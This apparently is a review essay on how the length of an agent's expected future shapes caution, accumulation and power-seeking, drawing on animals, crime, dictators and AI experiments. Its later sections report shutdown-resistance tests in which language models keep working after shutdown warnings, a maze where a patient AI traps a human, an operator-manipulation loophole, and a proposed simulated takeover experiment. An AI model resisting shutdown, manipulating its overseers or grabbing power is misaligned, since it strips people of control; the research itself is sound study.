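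McElreath suggests that assets may sometimes have the opposite effect, because a large, well-fed animal may be better at escaping predators or winning fights. In the example above, a thorough explorer with only a 5 per cent chance of dying would expect 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 offspring from boldness, so it should stop hiding. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* (Dingemanse and Wolf, 2010) describes a model with this kind of feedback, in which boldness improves an animal's size or condition, and a larger or fitter animal is less likely to be eaten when it is bold. Whether an animal with more to lose takes fewer risks therefore depends on whether its assets also protect it.

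### Breeding more when life may be short

An animal with little future left can also change how it divides its effort between breeding now and surviving to breed later. The terminal investment hypothesis is that it puts more into its current offspring, even if this shortens its life.

The hypothesis predicts that an animal should breed as much as it can when a threat is so severe that saving its strength is no longer worthwhile. If the threat is milder, the animal can protect its later breeding by resting and recovering. Older animals should need less of a threat to start breeding as much as they can, because they have fewer breeding seasons left.

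Experimenters usually test this by injecting animals with dead bacteria or other harmless material that triggers an immune response. They avoid real infections because sick animals might breed less simply because they were weak. In one well-known experiment, Bonneaud and colleagues vaccinated female house sparrows during the breeding season. The vaccinated birds were more likely to lay a replacement clutch and raised heavier nestlings, as the hypothesis predicts.

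*The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance* (Foo, Lagisz and colleagues, 2023) combined 96 papers of this kind on 54 species, from insects to mammals. On average, the treated animals invested about 4 per cent less in reproduction than the untreated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also produced about 9 per cent fewer or smaller offspring, eggs or litters, a statistically significant decrease. An earlier review had counted how many experiments found a significant effect and judged the evidence for terminal investment substantial.

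Age mattered more. Treated old animals invested about 18 per cent more than untreated old animals, while treated young animals invested about 6 per cent less than untreated young ones. Neither figure is reliably different from zero. The gap between old and young was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when Foo and colleagues used another standard measure of effect size. *Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment*, an experiment on Pacific field crickets, fits this pattern.

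An immune response that does no lasting harm may be too weak a signal of approaching death. If so, the experiments provide little evidence about animals that really are about to die. Foo and colleagues also describe a mathematical model in which breeding itself damages the body. In that model, most animals under threat do better by breeding less.

In terminal investment, an animal near the end of its life uses its energy instead of saving it. An old cricket, for example, puts its last energy into breeding, much as an impatient investor cashes in early. This behavior supports the claim that agents with short futures accumulate less, but it is weaker evidence on whether they take more dangerous gambles.

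### Weak results across species

A broader prediction, called the pace-of-life syndrome, is that animals that grow fast, breed early and die young are also bold and aggressive. In *Paceless life?*, Royauté, Berdal and colleagues combined 179 estimates from 42 articles that compare individuals of the same species. The average correlation in the predicted direction was 0.06, which chance could explain. The correlation was 0.23 among invertebrates and 0.02 among vertebrates. Females tended to show the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.16.

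These figures are only partly about the length of the future. Of the 179 estimates, 126 relate behaviour to features of the body such as metabolism and hormones. Behaviour had a correlation of 0.12 with life history, which includes growth, breeding and lifespan, and 0.14 with lifespan alone. Both correlations are in the predicted direction but could be due to chance. Darmis and Guenther (2026) still describe the support for the hypothesis as mixed in *Evidence for Environment‐Specific Pace‐of‐Life Syndromes*.

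Individual species differ widely. In *Boldness suppresses hoarding behavior in food hoarding season and reduces over‐wintering survival*, shy wild Mongolian gerbils observed in captivity hoarded more food than bold ones and were more likely to survive the winter, so caution and accumulation went together. *Ecological conditions drive pace-of-life syndromes* compared two populations of mosquitofish and found that slower growth and breeding went with greater boldness, contrary to the prediction. In *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season*, neither breeding condition nor season affected how yellow-necked mice explored an unfamiliar space, although both should change how many offspring a mouse stands to lose.

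The results may be weak because some animals are in better condition than others. A healthy animal may expect to live longer but also be able to take risks more safely, which would hide the effect of having more to lose.

Boldness in a laboratory may also not be dangerous. Biologists often measure it by how soon an animal leaves a shelter or approaches a strange object. *Early-life intraguild predation risk produces adaptive personalities in predatory mites* notes that a meta-analysis by Smith and Blumstein (2008) suggested that bold animals have more offspring but may die sooner, while one by Moiron and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion about survival. If bold animals don't die sooner, boldness doesn't put their future at risk, so under the asset-protection principle, animals with more to lose have no reason to be less bold.

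### Life expectancy and violence in Chicago and London

Wilson and Daly (1997), in *Life expectancy, economic inequality, homicide, and reproductive timing in Chicago neighbourhoods*, apply similar reasoning to people. Between 1988 and 1993, homicide rates in the city's neighbourhoods differed more than a hundredfold, and male life expectancy at birth ranged from 54 to 77 years. Wilson and Daly excluded homicides from the life expectancy figures, since murders themselves shorten average lives. Neighbourhoods with shorter life expectancy still had much higher homicide rates. Adding economic inequality improved the prediction of these rates, but adding median household income did not. Wilson and Daly argue that people who expect to die young give less weight to the future and are readier to take dangerous risks in competition with others.

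In *Economic Inequality, Life Expectancy, and Interpersonal Violence in London Neighborhoods*, McLaughlin and Pound (2024) found a similar link for violence that is rarely fatal. They compared 533 London districts between 2010 and 2012, using police records of violent crime and ambulance records of assaults. The correlation between male life expectancy and violent crime was −0.57. With income, inequality and female life expectancy held constant, a district where men lived 1 per cent (about ten months) longer had about 8 per cent less violent crime. Inequality also predicted violence, but much less strongly.

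These correlations are strong, but expected lifespan probably doesn't cause all of them. Heavy drinking, drug use and poor mental health can shorten lives and also lead to violence. Violence can damage the health of people who survive it or live near it. And residents who can afford to leave a violent district may be healthier than those who stay.

Differences in life expectancy also seem to change the value of a young man's future too little to explain such large differences. In the London data, male life expectancy ranges from about 74 to 92 years. If one good year now is worth one unit, a 20-year-old with γ = 0.97 per year values 54 more years at 26.9 units and 72 more at 29.6, a difference of only 10 per cent. At γ = 0.9, the two futures are worth almost exactly the same. Young men who commit violent crimes tend to be impatient, so the length of their old age should matter less to them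 than to almost anyone else.

Deaths among people their own age could matter much more. A teenager who has been to the funerals of several friends may doubt that he will reach 30, and even an impatient person cares about the next ten years. To test this, researchers have to ask young people how long they expect to live.

### Young people who expect to die early

In *Might Not Be a Tomorrow* (2009), Brezina, Tekin and Topalli combined a national survey of American adolescents with interviews with young offenders in Atlanta. They found that those who expected to die young were more involved in crime. Alex Piquero (2016) reported a similar link among serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix whom researchers had followed for several years. McLaughlin and Pound also cite research linking a shorter perceived life expectancy to antisocial behaviour.

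A young man who carries a gun and sells drugs has good reason to expect an early death, so crime must explain part of the link between offending and expecting to die young. Following people over time helps separate cause from effect, because their expectations at one interview can predict later offences. But someone already in a gang may both expect to die young and later offend more because of the gang.

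Crime also isn't always the kind of gamble in the asset-protection model. If the main danger is a prison sentence next year, someone who expects to be dead by then has less reason to fear it, even if he fears being shot tonight as much as anyone does.

### When a test or a treatment changes the years ahead

Better evidence comes from events that change how long people expect to live without changing much else. Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age and is fatal within about 20 years. The child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show whether they have.

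In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2013), Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey compared people who began with the same risk of Huntington's disease but learned at different times whether they had it. Those who learned early that they had it were less likely to finish university or train for a job, and they invested less in their long-term health. Oster and her co-authors estimate that differences in life expectancy could explain about a tenth of the differences in university enrolment between countries.

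Suppose a course costs 3 units and then raises a person's income by 0.2 units a year. For two equally patient people, both with γ = 0.97, the extra income is worth 2.4 units to the one with 15 working years ahead and 4.7 to the one with 40, so only the second should take the course.

Huntington's disease could also affect concentration and mood before a doctor notices any symptoms, which would make studying harder whatever future the person expected. Most people at risk choose not to take the test, so those who do may be unusual.

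Baranov and Kohler (2018) studied rural Malawi as free HIV treatment, which lengthened lives, reached more clinics. People who lived closer to a clinic began to save more and spend more on their children's schooling. Baranov and Kohler attribute this mainly to a lower fear of death, because the change was not limited to people who needed the drugs. Clinics may benefit nearby areas in other ways, but comparing the same areas before and after treatment arrived accounts for many fixed differences between areas.

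These findings support the claim that a longer future leads people to accumulate more, but the evidence on caution is more complicated. In *HIV and Sexual Behavior Change* (2012), Emily Oster found that Africans who could expect to live longer if they avoided HIV were more likely to respond to the epidemic by avoiding risky sex, as the asset-protection principle predicts. But HIV treatment gives people more years to lose and also makes infection less deadly. Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006) found that treatment made Americans with HIV more sexually active, partly because they were healthier. A longer life expectancy can therefore come with more risky behaviour if whatever lengthens life also makes that behaviour less dangerous.

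### Why a secure ruler plunders less

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson applied this reasoning to rulers, starting with bandits. A roving bandit takes everything a village has, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and keeps rivals out does better to take only part of what people produce each year, so that they keep producing. He may even pay for roads and defence, because they increase what he can tax. Olson's example is the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who was popular for driving out a roving gang although he taxed people heavily himself.

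This restraint lasts only if the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose he can confiscate property worth 100 units now or leave it alone and collect 5 units of tax from it every year. With γ = 0.97 per year and a 1 per cent yearly risk of losing power, the tax is worth about 126 units to him, so he does better to leave the property alone. If the risk is 5 per cent, the tax is worth only about 64 units and he does better to confiscate the property.

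A ruler who cares about an heir may look beyond his own lifetime. Olson thought this was why subjects might sincerely wish their king a long life and be glad of a clear line of succession. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) found that, where little limited a ruler's power, economies grew faster under hereditary rulers than under others, as this argument suggests.

*Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer, Knack and Olson, 1996) tested the main claim and found that property and contracts were more secure under autocrats who had been in power longer. But protecting property may itself help a ruler stay in power. Time in power is also a poor measure of how much longer a ruler can expect to stay, since an 80-year-old who has ruled for 40 years can't expect another 40.

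Joseph Wright (2008) instead used conditions in each country to estimate how likely its dictator was to stay in power. Foreign aid tended to go with economic growth under dictators who could expect to stay, and with slower growth under those who could not. This estimate is closer to what Olson's argument requires, but the conditions that make a dictator secure may also help the economy directly.

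### Less plunder, more control

A ruler who leaves property alone may want just as much power as one who seizes it. In the example above, the secure ruler collects 150 units over 30 years, while the insecure one takes 100 and leaves less to tax. The secure ruler also has more reason to build a tax office, a police force and an army, which are expensive at first but useful for decades. Olson's argument therefore implies that a secure ruler takes property more slowly and probably ends up with more power.

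In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik explains how dictators take power from their own allies. He counts 303 dictators who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008, 205 of whom were overthrown by insiders in coups. A new dictator therefore depends on colleagues who could remove him. He can weaken them gradually by appointing loyal officials, controlling information and taking over ministries. His colleagues could rebel at each step, but they might fail and lose everything, so they may let a small step pass. After enough small steps, they can no longer threaten him.

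Accumulating power this way is risky, because each step adds to the chance of a coup, and many dictators fall before they are secure. Those who become secure have more power than when they started, so evidence that long-serving rulers plunder less is compatible with their control growing steadily.

Jun Koga Sudduth (2017) found that dictators were more likely to purge powerful colleagues when those colleagues were least able to strike back, for example soon after a successful coup had brought the dictator to power. One might expect frightened dictators to purge more than secure ones, but purging rivals who can strike back could provoke the coup it was meant to prevent.

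Saddam Hussein used both slow and sudden methods to gain power. As deputy to Iraq's president, he spent about a decade building up the security services and placing his supporters in them. He became president in July 1979, and within days he had senior members of his own party arrested and executed. By then, resistance had little chance of succeeding. He invaded Iran the following year.

### Leaders with little left to lose

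A leader who expects to lose office may start or prolong a war, even if it is a bad risk for the country, because victory is his only hope of staying in power. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, a term George Downs and David Rocke applied to war in 1994.

Suppose a leader values staying in office at 100 units, peaceful retirement at 40, and prison or death at zero. A war has a 30 per cent chance of victory, which would keep him in office. Defeat would mean prison or death.

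| Leader's prospects if he keeps the peace | Value of peace | Value of war |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of staying, otherwise retirement | 97 | 30 |
| 20% chance of staying, otherwise retirement | 52 | 30 |
| 20% chance of staying, otherwise prison or death | 20 | 30 |

Only the last leader should go to war. The second leader is just as likely to lose office, but he has a comfortable retirement to protect. If office and retirement would both last the same number of years, greater patience would raise all six values by the same proportion, so it would change nobody's choice.

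In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders with a higher risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. But their book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) separated ordinary removal, such as an election defeat, from removal by force. Leaders who feared removal by force were more likely to start conflicts because they had little to hope for from peace, a reason that leaders who expected an ordinary removal did not have.

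The table fits the later result and explains why insecurity as a whole need not lead to war. It doesn't explain why secure leaders would start more crises than insecure ones. A likely reason is that a secure leader can survive a defeat. Suppose his position is worth 97, and war gives him an even chance of a victory that raises it to 117 or a defeat that lowers it to only 91. War is then worth 104 on average, so he should fight. Saddam Hussein, for example, stayed in power for twelve years after his defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Leaders this secure don't risk their future by going to war, so having a long future gives them little reason to avoid it.

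Argentina's military government is a common example of the gamble. In 1982, during an economic crisis and growing protests, it invaded the Falkland Islands. Britain retook them within weeks, and the president, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power days after the surrender. Historians disagree about how far trouble at home drove the decision. One case also can't show how often threatened leaders choose war, and many others have given up office quietly.

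### Old leaders and last terms

Older leaders have shorter expected futures, even when nobody is trying to overthrow them. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) compared leaders from 1875 to 2002 and found that older ones were generally more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them. This pattern did not hold in dictatorships dominated by one person.

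The general result fits the idea that leaders with less time left have less to lose. It conflicts with the evidence that ordinary people become more cautious as they age, but a leader who orders an attack rarely risks his own life, so the asset-protection principle may not apply to him. An old leader may also want to secure his place in history while he can, or may have more experience and a firmer hold on office than a young one. If the last explanation is right, the result agrees with Chiozza and Goemans's evidence that secure leaders start more crises, and has little to do with a short life expectancy.

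Term limits shorten a leader's future in office by a known amount without changing his life expectancy. *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2014) used records of term limits in 177 countries from 1816 to 2001. Democracies rarely fight one another, but the study found that this holds only when their leaders can be re-elected. Two democracies whose leaders could not run again were about as likely to come into conflict as other pairs of countries. In countries with a limit of two terms, conflict was more likely in the second term than in the first.

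A president in a final term is like a player in the last round of a repeated game. Voters can no longer punish him for an unpopular war, so he has less reason to avoid one. He isn't gambling for resurrection, since no victory will give him a third term. Comparing first and second terms within the same countries removes many of the differences that affect comparisons between secure and insecure rulers. Some remain, because only presidents who won re-election serve a second term, and they may be more confident or popular than the rest.

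## Tests on artificial agents

Researchers can change the length of an artificial agent's future while keeping everything else the same, which they can't do when comparing presidents with different term lengths. They have done this precisely in mathematical models and small simulated worlds. Language models are harder to test because nobody knows how patient they are, or whether they have a stable level of patience.

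### Agents that can run out of resources

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent whose rewards are added to a budget. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over a fixed number of rounds and counts every round equally. If its budget falls to zero, it has to stop and gets nothing from the remaining rounds. A reward R changes a budget of b to b + max(−b, R), so the agent can never lose more than it has.

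The threat of having to stop makes the agent cautious, but the cap on losses encourages it to gamble. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget and many rounds left, it tends to pick the action most likely to keep it going. With a small budget and few rounds left, it tends to pick the action with the largest possible gains and ignore how large the losses could be.

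In one of their examples, a player starts with $1 and chooses a coin in each round. The safe coin always pays $1. The risky coin is equally likely to win or lose $10, so its average payoff is zero, but a player with $1 can only lose $1. The table gives the player's average final budget for each first choice, assuming the best possible play afterwards.

| Rounds left | Safe coin first | Risky coin first |
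|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

The poor player should therefore gamble in a short game and play safe in a long one. A player who starts with $20 should choose the safe coin in all three.

This supports the argument for caution, but only for gambles with a temporary prize, like Agar's trip to the cinema. Suppose the risky coin instead had an even chance of immediately and permanently raising the player's income from $1 to $3 a round, and otherwise ended the game. It would then earn an average of $5 over three rounds, against $4 from playing safe throughout, and $15.50 over ten rounds, against $11.

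The cap on losses also makes the agent hard to deter. In another example, an AI assistant's user ends the conversation if their satisfaction falls to zero. A moderately detailed answer adds 7 points of satisfaction on average. A very detailed one adds only 4.5, because it has a 5 per cent chance of reducing satisfaction by 100 points. But if the user's satisfaction is at 10 and one round is left, the assistant can lose only 10 points, and the very detailed answer becomes the better choice, with an average gain of 9 points compared with 8. Raising the penalty from 100 points to 1,000 would not change that choice. Designers would have to offer a higher reward for a safe alternative, much as Forethought proposes paying AI systems not to rebel.

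Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models. With ten rounds to play, all five chose the safe coin. With three rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which reason at length before they answer, chose the risky coin when allowed as much thinking as they needed, but the safe coin when told to think as little as possible. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which lack this kind of reasoning, chose the safe coin.

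The prompt told the models to maximise their expected returns, so the test measured their arithmetic more than their attitude to risk. The correct choice had an expected return only 37.5 cents higher, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. But the result does show that a model can look cautious because it has miscalculated, which matters when inferring a model's attitude to risk from its choices.

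### What a patient agent can see in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) is an earlier paper that calculated power directly. Its measure, POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. The paper calculated it for two agents with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human first learns the best behaviour for an empty maze. The AI then learns the best response to that behaviour, which the human can no longer change.

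A single agent with a very low discount factor (γ) has the most POWER at junctions, wherever they are in the maze. With γ = 0.99, it has the most POWER near the centre, from which it can reach everything fairly quickly.

Harris and simonsdsuo measured how the POWER of one of two agents varied with the POWER of the other across all their possible positions. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

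| Rule | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| The agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell made the impatient pair less opposed, because both now had a reason to keep away from each other. But it made the patient pair more opposed, because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the patient AI had the most POWER in positions where it could do this. Harris and simonsdsuo informally observed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

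Patience can make an agent value a way of controlling others that a less patient agent would overlook. But patience did not make the two agents more opposed overall. The patient pair was less opposed when the agents could share a cell, and the correlation was the same at both discount factors when they could not. The trap carries no risk for the AI, since the human cannot learn to avoid it or fight back, so the maze cannot show whether a patient agent would take risks to gain control.

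### How patient are language models?

Researchers measure a language model's patience much as they measure a person's, by offering it sums of money at different dates. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, then calculates the annual interest rate that best fits each model's answers. To check whether models can choose correctly, it also gives them an interest rate to apply, from 1 to 20 per cent. Because the prompt tells the model that it is choosing for a user, the answers reflect what the model treats as good advice and may not reflect how it would weigh its own future.

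*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard set of 27 such choices and found that models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. The paper uses the hyperbolic curve 1/(1+kt), where t is the delay and k is about 0.013 for people. If t is in days, a typical person values $100 due in 100 days at about $43 now. A model that discounts at a fifth of that rate values it at about $79.

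These measurements are not very stable. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models write out their reasoning before choosing, a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) favoured immediate rewards more, while one with 8 billion became more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting, and found that most models' choices did not change in the regular way that discounting predicts. A model that does not reliably prefer a larger extra payment for the same wait cannot have a meaningful discount factor.

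Some models also fail when patience should not matter. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and specified a deadline of between one and five years. Only the smaller payment could arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B, a small model made by Alibaba, chose the larger one about half the time. Its answers depended mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models tested, only some of the most capable, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

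A model's answer may also imitate human impatience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* reproduces a 2025 conversation in which a user asks a chatbot how it chose between small sums. The chatbot replies that it has no preferences of its own and estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. Such explanations may not describe how the model produced its answer, but this one is plausible because models learn from text that includes many accounts of these experiments.

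*Utility Engineering* (2025) asks models to compare many outcomes and tests whether one consistent scale of values can explain their choices. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, larger models' preferences fit such a scale better. The paper analyses temporal discounting, power-seeking and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) separately. Comparing these scores across models could show whether more patient models value power more. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, so a correlation would not show that patience was the cause.

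To find the cause, researchers need to change one model's patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report an early way to do this in Qwen3-4B. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes short-term from long-term answers, and added it while the model was running. This raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, and subtracting the pattern lowered them. A slightly stronger adjustment made the model's writing worse, so the method works only over a limited range.

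Experimenters could use the same method to test whether a more patient model gambles differently, but the added pattern may change more than the model's patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' preferences about risk and time were entangled, so experimenters would have to check that the pattern does not change the model's attitude to immediate gambles.

### Do models resist being shut down?

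Shutdown tests provide the closest evidence of what models will do to preserve their future. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and the models ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

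Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Instructing them to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then clarified these instructions further. Thorstad reports that the three models they tested no longer resisted when told that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to request problems. The models also stopped resisting when told that the shutdown would erase them and make way for a more capable system. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were protecting a long future, because they would then have had more reason to resist a permanent shutdown than an interruption.

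In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a much wider range of work. They took recordings of AI agents fixing software and doing other computer tasks, inserted a request to stop, and observed the next response. The stated reason for stopping might be, for example, an order from a human overseer or a nearly exhausted budget. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator.

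In 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software bugs), 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' work, and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks). Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid an unauthorised request in a file or query result and the model should not have stopped. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

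| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

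Much of the apparent resistance therefore came from uncertainty about who was asking. Fable 5 always complied when it could check the request, but carried on in nearly a quarter of cases when it could not. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely resisted, but it also stopped for most of the hidden requests, so its resistance rate is low partly because it tends to obey whatever it reads.

In the recordings of developers' work, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so uncertainty about the request doesn't explain all of them. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Some failures were probably mistakes about the format, since in about 18 per cent of the non-compliant responses the model agreed to stop but chose the option to defer.

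### Why these rates do not measure patience

In all of these tests, the model had an unfinished task and could continue with almost no downside. Thornley's first theorem implies that even a slight preference for continuing is then enough to make an agent resist shutdown. An agent with γ = 0.5 that wants to answer one more maths problem would resist as reliably as one with γ = 0.999.

Resistance did not consistently fall when the request came later, although a model near the end of its task has less future to protect. On SWE-bench Verified, resistance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end, and models that resisted late were more likely to say they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mainly because it became less likely to call the request suspicious. On the developers' recordings, the overall rate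 hardly changed.

Even a clear trend would be ambiguous, because nobody knows when a model gets what it values. An agent that values only the finished task has the most to lose near the end. At γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 12 per cent of its full value with 20 steps left and 81 per cent with two left. At γ = 0.99, the figures are 82 and 98 per cent. An agent that values each step of work equally has the most to lose at the start.

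A better test would let the agent give up points to avoid shutdown and would vary how much work remains. Suppose each problem is worth one point and a shutdown would make the agent lose all the remaining problems. With five problems left, an agent with γ = 0.9 per problem would give up at most 4.1 points to prevent the shutdown, and one with γ = 0.99 at most 4.9, a difference that would be hard to detect. With 50 left, the limits would be about 10 and 40 points. A model whose goal was to complete its list might give up many points in both cases, so the experimenter should also include open-ended work that has no list to complete.

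ShutdownMod also doesn't cover more ambitious ways an agent might protect its future. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would count as fully compliant. They also tested only goals that the task supplied. A goal that a model acquired in training might last much longer than one task and give the model more reason to resist being stopped.

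### Training agents not to care how long they run

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues tried to train simple agents to have no preference between a short life and a long one, as Thornley's remedy requires. They used small grids like the one Thorstad describes, with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown.

The training scores each run by the value of the coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so long runs have no automatic advantage. It then reduces the reward each time the agent repeats a length it has already chosen in the same series. In a simplified version with a 10 per cent reduction, four perfect long runs earn 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, or about 3.4 in total, while two perfect long runs and two perfect short ones earn 3.8. The agent cannot remember its earlier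 runs, so its best strategy is to choose between the lengths at random.

The agents learned to do roughly that, and still collected coins effectively within whichever length they chose. Agents given ordinary rewards for coins almost always chose the length that gave them more. Cullen and colleagues have since applied the method to more complex agents and to language models.

These results show that training can produce the random choices that Thornley's argument starts from. They are weaker evidence that an agent making such choices will refuse to give anything up for a longer life, as the argument predicts. The grids also contain nothing like Thornley's example of theft, so they do not show whether the training makes agents reckless about actions that would get them shut down.

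### An experiment that could separate the two effects

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave language models a coin game that varies the length of the future and offers a gamble. But a player has to choose between saving and gambling in each round, so more of one always means less of the other, and winning brings neither lasting income nor safety. A better experiment would offer accumulation and a grab for power as separate choices and count how often the agent makes each one.

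Suppose a simulated agent earns one unit per step. It can invest once, giving up one unit now for an extra 0.1 units at every later step. It can also attempt one takeover, which doubles its income for good if it succeeds and ends the run if it fails. The experimenter sets the discount factor, the chance of success, and the hazard before and after a takeover. These predictions then follow from the formulas for a single agent.

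| Hazard per step | Chance of success | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% before, 0.5% after | 30% | Neither | Neither | Invests and attempts |
| 5% before and after | 30% | Neither | Neither | Invests only |
| 0.5% before, 5% after | 60% | Attempts only | Neither | Invests only |

The most patient agent invests in all three settings, but attempts the takeover only where success would make it safe. In the last setting, only the least patient agent attempts it. Counting investments and takeovers together would hide this difference.

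Agents that learn by trial and error might not match these predictions. Distant rewards are harder to learn from, so a patient agent that never attempts a takeover may not have discovered that a takeover would lead to more reward. Comparing each agent's behaviour with the calculated best behaviour would help to show whether the agent is cautious or has failed to learn.

With a language model, the experimenter could state how many rounds remain and separately use the method of Rios-Sialer and colleagues to change how much weight the model gives to later rounds. The instructions should say that investing and attempting a takeover are both allowed, because otherwise the model might refuse an option only because it thinks that option is forbidden. The experimenter should also ask the model to calculate the value of each option, because an arithmetic error could make it appear cautious or power-hungry.
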